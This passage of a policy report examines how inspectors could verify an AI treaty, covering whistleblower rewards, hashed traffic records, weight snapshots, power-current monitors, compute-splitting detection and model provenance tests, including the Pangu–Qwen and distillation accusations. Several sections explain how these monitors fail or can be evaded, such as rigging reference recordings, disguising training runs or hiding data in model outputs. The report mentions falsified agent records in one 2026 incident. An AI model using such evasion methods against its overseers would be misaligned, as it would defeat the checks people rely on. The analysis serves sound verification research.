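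Rahman accepts that no single measure would stop a determined state, but argues that the measures would work together. This argument is convincing for a company, which would have to deceive its bank, the customs service and its employees separately. A government may control all three, so one secrecy order could defeat several measures at once.

### Paying people to talk

People who work on a secret project can answer questions that records can't, such as whether the chips are for training and who gave the orders. A project with more staff is also more likely to leak. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

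1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose p, the chance that any one staff member exposes the project, is 0.5%. A project with 20 staff would then have a 10% chance of exposure, and one with 500 staff a 92% chance. If fear of the government reduces p to 0.01%, the chance for 500 staff falls to 5%. These invented figures show why Rahman could rate whistleblower programmes high against companies and low against states. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use, and think their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

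Rewards are meant to raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), a bill to do something similar for chip smuggling, passed that chamber on 20 May 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the bill as pending in the House of Representatives on 11 June, and it has apparently not moved since.

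The House version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would also pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fine if their tip led to a fine of more than $1 million, according to a summary of the bill. People who are not US citizens could claim the reward, and employees who suffered retaliation could sue.

These terms would suit a clerk at a shipping firm in California better than an engineer at a state laboratory abroad. The engineer couldn't use an American court to get out of prison or to protect relatives. The engineer might also get no reward, because the reward comes out of a fine, and a government that broke an AI agreement would be unlikely to pay a fine. An agreement that relied on insiders would need its own reward fund and a way to get them and their families out of the country.

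Mordechai Vanunu's case shows the danger of whistleblowing. Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details of its secret weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Rewards could also attract false reports. Some refugees told the yellow rain investigators other people's stories as their own, even without the offer of millions of dollars. A tip is therefore better used as a reason to inspect a site or check serial numbers than as proof of a violation.

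### Flerov and the silent journals

Investigators can sometimes learn from the fact that scientists have stopped publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through American physics journals in a university library at Voronezh to see who had responded to the discovery. He found no responses, and the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

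Flerov correctly concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940, and by 1942 their government had a bomb programme. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941, so Flerov's letter was not the only reason that Soviet work resumed later in 1942.

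The silence could also have had a different cause, since many American physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, and had no time to write about uranium. But fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and it disappeared from the journals while they kept publishing other research. If such a silence had a 90% chance of occurring with a secret bomb project and a 5% chance without one, its likelihood ratio was 18.

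An investigator could learn much less about AI from the same silence today, because leading companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it disclosed neither the model's size nor the computation used to train it. If researchers who take new jobs have a 60% chance of going quiet anyway, the ratio falls from 18 to 1.5.

Hiring is also an unreliable sign of an undeclared project. A hidden data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and technicians, but so do the many legal ones under construction, and a government could transfer staff without advertising the jobs. It would be more suspicious if several specialists in large training runs left their jobs within a few months, named no new employer and stopped appearing at conferences, though they might have gone to a legal defence project.

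The draft treaty's restrictions on research would further weaken a halt in publishing as a clue to an undeclared project, because researchers who obeyed the restrictions would stop publishing too. The clue would become useful again only if investigators could find out in some other way where those researchers were, such as from a register of specialists and their employers.

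## Records of past workloads inside declared data centres

An inspector who enters a declared data centre can count the chips and see what they are doing that day, but finding out what they did last month is much harder. A chip keeps the model's weights and the data it is working on in fast memory, which later jobs overwrite. Uranium particles stayed in an Iranian workshop even after workers had altered it, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has only answered customers' questions. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that permitted and forbidden training use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

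The operator may still have logs and files from the run. But whoever controls the computers can edit or delete them, and the falsified agent records in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 show that this is a practical problem. Investigators therefore need records made during the run that the operator cannot change later.

### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte (256-bit) hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash.

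An operator can use a hash to commit to a file without revealing it. The operator gives the inspector the hash, called a commitment, and keeps the file. If the inspector demands the file a year later, the operator has to produce the original, because an altered version would not match the hash.

A commitment shows that a file has not changed since the operator committed to it, but the operator could commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one. Inspectors therefore also need some control over how the data are collected.

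### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit proposed having the chips collect the data. The chip's built-in software would save a copy of the weights held in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days, and record a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it could swap in other weights just beforehand. The operator would keep the copies, along with a transcript of each training run containing the data in order, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model.

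Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that produced them, and the inspectors would check the transcript by repeating parts of the training. Each chip holds a fragment of a large model, but that fragment contains millions of numbers. Shavit thought it plausible, though unproven, that nobody could invent a second believable transcript ending in exactly those numbers.

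The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the training run. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips a year at an owner with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of that size within 30 days of its end. With ten million chips to cover, they would need about 300,000 checks a year. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

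The scheme needs chips whose built-in software the operator cannot replace. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security. Shavit expected such tampering to leave physical damage that inspectors could find. Chips also could not reliably distinguish a training run from, say, a climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt.

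### Recording what enters and leaves

A newer proposal does not rely on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) describes a system that would record all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Every cable to the outside world would pass through a gateway device that would hash the traffic's contents in small groups of packets. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the readable data.

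Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no trade secrets are leaking. To assure the inspectors that the operator is not hiding messages in the technical details of the traffic, the gateway overwrites those details, where necessary with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and evens out the timing of the packets.

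The operator also keeps an index of what each hash covers. In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, a word or part of a word. One customer's answer is 120 tokens long and the next customer's is 70, so the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the inspectors later challenge that hash, the operator sends both questions and both answers to a secure computing facility. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the result matches the original hash, the data centre sent those answers.

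Storage would be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of traffic for each token. In a year that makes

| Record | Who keeps it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, one for each packet | Inspectors | 200 petabytes |
| Readable data | Operator | 1,260 petabytes |

Hard drives for the readable data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would cut the inspectors' share to 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes).

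Grouping tokens also protects customers' privacy. If each hash covered a single token, an inspector could identify it by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that within a month, a specialised chip could recover a meaningful phrase of up to about seven tokens from its hash, so each hash should cover at least ten tokens.

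A more basic limit is that the gateway records the traffic but not the computing. An operator could still use the chips for a secret training run, and would face an obstacle only when it tried to take the finished model out of the building. Even that obstacle is incomplete, because a model's answers can vary slightly for innocent technical reasons, and the operator could hide data in that variation. In the paper's worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Someone would also have to guard the building to make sure it had no other outside connection.

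### Rerunning a sample

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working draft by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would keep the readable data inside the operator's building. An isolated room there would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. The inspectors would choose hashes at random. Each set of computers would check the operator's data against those hashes, rerun the work and compare its results with the others', and nothing would leave the room unless they agreed.

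The heavy computing could run on ordinary AI chips that nobody fully trusts. A small, simple computer would give the chips the original input but not the answer the operator claims to have got, so they could match that answer only by doing the computation.

The formula for finding missing chips in a random sample also works for records. If a share p of the operator's records is false, n random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>:

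| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so a few thousand can be enough for a site that handles billions of requests. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit in three hours, or about 0.4% of a month. If the operator covered those hours with false records, about 750 checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding one.

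This calculation assumes that the hidden run has false records. If the operator had instead reported the chips as idle or broken during those three hours, every workload record would be genuine and the checks would find nothing. Inspectors would therefore need to account for each chip's time as well as its output, which is harder because data centres always have some machines that really are idle or broken.

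Honest records can also fail to match when a workload is rerun. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which may change a model's answer. Rerunning inference on the same type of hardware with the same software and settings can give exactly the same result, but only if the operator has recorded all those details. If one honest record in 10,000 still failed to match, 750 checks would produce a false alarm at about 7% of honest sites, and a mismatch would have a likelihood ratio of about 13. If one in 1,000 failed, more than half of honest sites would have at least one mismatch, and the ratio would drop below 2.

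Cankaya accordingly distinguishes two kinds of failure. An operator who can't produce data matching a hash has failed the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault, and the inspectors would have to investigate. The draft does not specify how, but it says the two sides need to agree on a procedure in advance, since a cheat could blame a malfunction and an overeager inspector could treat every software bug as a breach.

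Inspectors could also check a machine for data it shouldn't be storing by filling its memory with random data and then demanding random pieces of it back at short notice. If the machine had kept another file, such as the weights of a secret model, it would not have room for all the random data. Filling the fast memory of several hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours.

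### Measuring the electricity supply

Inspectors can also record the work as it happens by measuring the current flowing into a chip. Each weight update during training draws current in a distinctive pattern that inference lacks. The operator's software cannot falsify the readings of a meter it does not control.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Software trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It did worse when the researchers disguised the training. With the hardest disguise, it detected between 48% and 88% of cases, depending on the model, and adding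 a test for the weight update raised this to at least 98%.

The weakness of that approach is that someone has to guess in advance how an operator might disguise forbidden work. In an experiment published in November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead gave the software examples only of the work that an operator had declared, and the software raised an alarm at anything else.

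The experiment also used one H200. A coil around its supply cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total. The declared work consisted of idling and running a small language model for customers, which involves reading their questions and generating answers. The undeclared work included undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI computing. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored how much each one differed from the declared work.

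The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including disguised training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which short bursts of training alternated with declared inference. An alarm required three unusual windows out of five. The software detected all 188 bursts, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3 seconds.

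There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. Because the chip saw so little use, Kimpson could not rule out a rate as high as about six false alarms an hour when it was serving customers. Even a small fraction of that rate would be unmanageable in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

#### When the reference is incomplete

The method depends on reference recordings of the declared work. The software uses one set to learn what normal activity looks like and another to choose the threshold for how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. Kimpson tested what happened when idle time was missing from one or both sets.

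| Reference recordings | Hidden bursts of training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Caught all 188 | 1 in 8.8 hours |
| No idle time in either set | Alarm already on for 164 of 188 | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time only in the set for the threshold | Missed all 188 | None |

When neither set included idle time, the software flagged an idle chip as a violation, and inspectors would have noticed that something was wrong. In the last case, the software scored idle time as so unusual that it raised the threshold above the scores for training. It then flagged nothing, whatever the chip did, and from outside this would have looked like a monitor working perfectly and an operator behaving honestly.

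An operator could cause the same failure on purpose if inspectors did not supervise the reference recordings. Kimpson recommends occasionally running known training to check that the alarm goes off. The monitor that missed all 188 bursts also flagged only 0.17% of ordinary, undisguised training, so this test would have exposed it. But a monitor that passes the test might still miss better-disguised work. Inspectors would also need reference recordings from several days. In one test, software that used about four minutes of recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

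An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The software flagged 99.9% of single windows of hidden training and 0.6% of those of declared inference, so an alarm in one window was about 170 times as likely under hidden training. It also flagged nearly all windows of an undeclared scientific calculation, so the likelihood ratio between hidden training and that calculation was about 1.

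All these results came from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. The disguises were also fixed in advance, whereas a real operator could adjust them after learning what the software detected.

Current recordings are better for identifying the type of work than for measuring its amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that in the worst case, power measurements alone could not exclude hidden computation equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity, because some types of arithmetic are much faster and use much less energy per operation than others. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions. Power measurement is therefore useful alongside rerunning work, but is a poor substitute for it.

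### Work split into pieces

A developer could also divide a large training run into jobs that are each below an agreement's threshold and give them to different cloud companies. Each company's records would be accurate, but none would show the whole run. Researchers call this compute structuring, by analogy with split bank deposits.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies pool some of their records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs. These companies already know which customer rented which chips, for how long, and how much data moved between machines. The companies would report every large job to a central body, identifying the customer by a code.

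The central body would then look for jobs that belong together:

1. It compares each job's total operations, speed and internal data traffic with set thresholds. A job that exceeds any of them counts as possible training, whatever the customer calls it.
2. It adds up jobs by the same customer that ran one after another, since each could have continued from the last one's weights.
3. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data, as the parts of a shared training run normally must.
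4. If a total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within a few years, inspectors take a closer look.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job is of limited use against these rules, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. They accept that the method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model separately with almost no communication between them. When they wrote, researchers had cut the communication by a factor of 500, but only for small models on 32 chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less optimistic, arguing that such techniques already make it significantly more feasible to split training, and that cloud companies would struggle to detect this without sharing information.

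Seferis and Fist did not test their proposal on real records. It also depends on knowing who the customer is, which a buyer can hide by using front companies, as allegedly happened when servers were bought for Megaspeed. The thresholds are another difficulty. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist would collect records of jobs above 10^24 FLOP. The same margin under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would mean collecting records of every job above 10^22 FLOP, an amount of computation that 16 H100s can complete in a week, and many more than ten companies can supply 16 H100s.

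### Auditing a whole company

A simpler kind of record may be enough if the rule concerns how a company divides its computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies use no more than 15% of their computing to make AI more capable. The full version of the proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would require each company to log the chip-hours, chip type, time and responsible person or account for every job, so that compliance can be checked.

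The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, safety research and capabilities research, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing in that group was mislabelled capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include some of it 96% of the time. At 1%, the chance would be only 26%. The auditor would also have to recognise the work as capabilities research, and according to the proposal itself, the boundary between that and other work is hard to define.

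Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of such an audit would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. This is an estimate for a system that does not exist. If the 6% refers to a company's total computing, an auditor could easily tell a company that uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research from one that uses 15%, but could not tell 15% from 18%.

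The same error would be far too large for a fixed limit on training runs, because six per cent of a million H100-equivalents is 60,000, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under five hours. Lifland nevertheless argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, except switching the chips off, needs verified disclosures of this kind, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

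### How much of this exists

Much of the hardware for recording traffic is already on sale. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its trading network. The parts still need to be combined into a system that two hostile governments could both rely on.

| Method | State as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company logs and outside audits | Could start with existing technology; auditing methods untested |
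| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Design with a slow software simulation |
| Rerunning inference exactly | Works under fixed conditions; no complete auditing room |
| Wiping memory and checking it | Early experiments |
| Recognising work from supply current | Laboratory prototype on single chips |
| Detecting split workloads | Algorithm, not tested on real records |
| Weight snapshots taken by the chip | Design; many existing chips lack the security features |

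Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Inference is easier to record than training, because training traffic is much heavier and mostly stays inside the data centre. The field is still small. A May 2026 workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, one of the organisers.

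These records can't be created retrospectively. If an agreement came into force tomorrow, inspectors could not use any of these methods to find out what a data centre had computed last year, and would depend on whatever the operator had kept.

The records would also cover only chips that inspectors know about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared hardware from their proposal, and a state could keep perfect records at every declared site while training a forbidden model on smuggled chips elsewhere. The declared records would help only after such a model was discovered. If they were complete and none accounted for its training, investigators could conclude that it had been trained outside the declared sites.

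## Copied models and covert use: what weights and outputs reveal

Investigators may one day find a model that the records of declared data centres don't account for. If they can get its weights, or at least query it, they can test whether it was derived from a model they already know. It is harder to work out how much computing was used to make it, and it may be impossible to tell from the model alone who has been using it.

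### How a provenance test works

A provenance test starts from the null hypothesis that two developers trained their models independently. The tester calculates a test statistic, a number that measures how alike the models are in some respect. The p-value is the probability that independent models would look at least that much alike. A p-value of 0.01 means that one independent pair in 100 would do so by chance. It does not mean that the accused developer has a 1% chance of being innocent, because that also depends on how likely copying was beforehand.

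*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs both models' weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small calculating units. Their order is arbitrary, since shuffling the units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Developers start training from random weights, so there is no reason to expect the 500th unit in one model to resemble the 500th in another that was trained separately. If someone copies a model and trains it further, each unit changes a little but normally stays in its place.

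In the simplest version, the tester measures how similar the two sets of weights are, then shuffles one model's units 99 times and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. If the original order gives a closer match than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether paired units occupy the same position in both models.

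Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 pairs of related models. Many of the p-values were too small for the software to represent. The developers of Llemma, one of the related models, had started from the weights of Meta's Llama 2 and trained them on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in the original training. To check for false positives, the researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly found them independent.

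A copier could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test. It compares two sets of connections that must be reordered in the same way by any shuffle that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. It also works on models with different designs, and it still detected a copy after the researchers retrained any one of 32 layer components from scratch. For the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were distributed as p-values should be, but its false positive rate is not mathematically guaranteed.

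Neither test shows which model is the copy. Two related models may also both derive from a third, so investigators would need release dates or development records to establish the order.

### Tests that need only answers

Many developers keep their weights secret and let people use the model only through a website or program. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether such a model was derived from another, using the order of the other model's training data. Developers usually shuffle the texts before training, and a model predicts the texts it saw late in training slightly better than the early ones. If a suspect model predicts texts better the later they came in someone else's training run, it probably descends from that run. An independently trained model should show no such pattern, because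 the shuffled order had no influence on it.

The researchers tested more than 40 models that others had made by further training models from two open families. These models had 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six of them. The test requires the original developer to have kept a record of the order of the training data. An agreement could require developers to keep this record.

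A variant works on text alone, without access to the suspect model. It needs several hundred thousand tokens, or only a few hundred if the original developer repeats the last part of training several times, each time with the data in a different order.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a way to test, without training records, whether one model was derived from another. The tester gives the suspect model random prompts and counts how often its next token matches the alleged parent's, then checks whether the suspect matches the parent significantly more often than it matches unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the derived models.

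Those figures depend on what share of the tested models are copies. If half are copies, a test that flags 85% of them, and is right about 92% of the models it flags, must also flag about 7% of the others. A copy is then about 11.5 times as likely to be flagged as a model that is not a copy (the likelihood ratio). If only one in 100 suspect models were a copy, about nine in ten of the models flagged by the same test would not be copies.

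The choice of unrelated models for comparison also matters. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A newer paper, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, introduces a method that searches for prompts that reveal a particular model's distinctive preferences. In tests on about 700 variants of five models, the method kept false positives near zero.

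Most of this work assumes that the suspect isn't trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only the suspect's answers, explicitly excludes developers who detect the test questions and change the replies. A government hiding a model would have a strong reason to do that.

An accuser can also cheat by choosing the test inputs. *SELF* (2025) showed that carefully chosen inputs could make Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look like a copy of Meta's Llama 2 under an existing fingerprinting method, though the two models are unrelated. Investigators should therefore fix the inputs before they see the results, or let a neutral party choose them.

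### Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had said it trained the model from scratch. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Developers can make such a model from an ordinary one by duplicating parts of it and continuing the training, which is called upcycling.

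The accusation rested mainly on a simple statistic. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) took four sets of weights, called Q, K, V and O, from the part of each layer that relates words to one another. They calculated how widely the weights in each set varied and plotted the results layer by layer. They then measured the correlation between the two models' curves, where 1 means the curves have the same shape.

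| Set of weights | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Q | 0.867 |
| K | 0.928 |
| V | 0.939 |
| O | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family between 0.4 and 0.9. The curves also stayed much the same in models that developers acknowledged building from others, including one upcycled from an earlier Qwen model. Yoon and colleagues therefore had reasonable evidence that a copied model would closely match the original.

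Huawei's research lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models." The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that the lab said it had developed and trained the model independently. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said was properly licensed and marked.

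That could explain another clue, the Qwen copyright notice that zhangxinyue (2025) reported in Huawei's published code. A developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that a former employee also alleged that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

Critics argued that the match might be a coincidence, so the main question is how often unrelated models match this well. In its reply, HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* conceded that some models overlap in V and O, but argued that Pangu matched Qwen in too many other places. The concession matters because V and O gave the two highest correlations in the Pangu comparison.

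Yoon and colleagues' broadest comparison covered 12 models, or 66 pairs. Even if the other 65 pairs had all been unrelated and none had matched as closely, the true rate of chance matches could be as high as about 4.5%, at 95% confidence. The likelihood ratio could then be as low as 22. But many of the pairs were related, and each model appeared in 11 of them, so the sample is even weaker evidence about the rate of chance matches than this calculation assumes.

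The similarity is suspicious, but unlike Zhu and colleagues' first test, it has no reliable false positive rate. Huawei had published the weights, so outsiders could apply stricter tests. Huawei could also support its denial with saved intermediate versions of the model, since a model trained from scratch would start with random weights, not Qwen's.

### The distillation accusations

Tests on weights cannot detect distillation, because a distilled model learns from the answers of another model, its teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent of its teacher. Most of the evidence of distillation is therefore on the servers of the company that owns the teacher, and that company is usually also the accuser.

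On 23 February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) divides them as follows:

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data traced to specific researchers |
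| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic published these totals and an approximate example of the prompts, but not the logs, addresses or account records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic said that unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. It also competes with the accused companies and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

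Even complete logs of a company's prompts would not show what it did with the answers. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company collecting training data would do that, but so would programmers who wanted the best available coding assistant. Thousands of near-identical prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning are better evidence of distillation, because ordinary users have little reason to send them.

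In September the US government made a broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies described the companies' methods, such as buying access through resellers, and listed the models each had used. But their accounts of each company include no logs or samples that a reader could check.

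The advisory says DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but their dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These problems do not refute the accusation, but they make it harder to accept the advisory's other claims on trust.

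The Chinese government's known response came earlier, when American officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

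Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which gave it evidence that outsiders could check. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help improve a Qwen model. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described generating training material with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The documents show that Chinese developers distilled American models and that Beijing encouraged distillation in general, but not that the government told companies to distil American models or that the secret campaigns were as large as the agencies said.

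Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

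The student model itself provides only weak clues. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 identifying itself as Claude. Distillation could cause this, but so could ordinary web pages containing conversations with Claude. Early chatbots often called themselves ChatGPT because it was the main example of an AI assistant in their training data.

A deliberate mark would be stronger evidence. The American agencies advised companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, so that the answers are less useful for training. A company that kept a record of its alterations could later look for their effects in a suspect's model. Investigators who obtained the suspect's training data could also apply Kuditipudi and colleagues' text test to it, if the teacher model's developer had recorded the order of its own training data.

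### How much computing went into a model

An agreement that limits training runs depends on the amount of computation, which for most language models is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model takes about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights. For a mixture of experts, these figures apply only to the parameters the model uses for that token.

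The smallest Llama 2 model has about 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, such a run would be legal only with the inspectors' approval. But an investigator who found only the weights could count the parameters without knowing the number of training tokens. The next table shows how much the token count matters for a file of the same size.

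| Training tokens | FLOP for 7 billion parameters | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | No permission needed |
| 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| 30 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

The formula also leaves out failed runs and the computation a teacher model used to produce training data. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, it may generate many attempts that the developer discards. If the developer started from someone else's weights, the formula gives the computation for the whole lineage unless investigators can separate the original tokens from the later ones. For Llemma, training on the additional 750 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, well under half of the computation used to train its ancestor.

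An investigator might instead try to infer the training computation from how capable the model is. But as training methods improve, the same capability takes less computation. A developer with better methods than its rivals would need even less, and investigators might not know about those methods.

Distillation weakens the inference further. The Shanghai researchers assembled 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. If each example was 2,000 tokens long, training on all of them once would have taken

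6 × 72 × 10^9 × 21.5 × 10^6 ≈ 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaty's limit. The resulting model would not have all of o1's abilities, but it could gain some that would otherwise have required much more training. Training cost is misleading for a similar reason. The American agencies say DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained by distillation.

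A surprisingly good model from an unknown developer is a reason to ask for training records, but it doesn't prove there was a hidden training run. A weak model doesn't rule out a hidden run, since the run may have gone badly or the developer may be keeping a better version secret.

### Use that leaves traces, and use that does not

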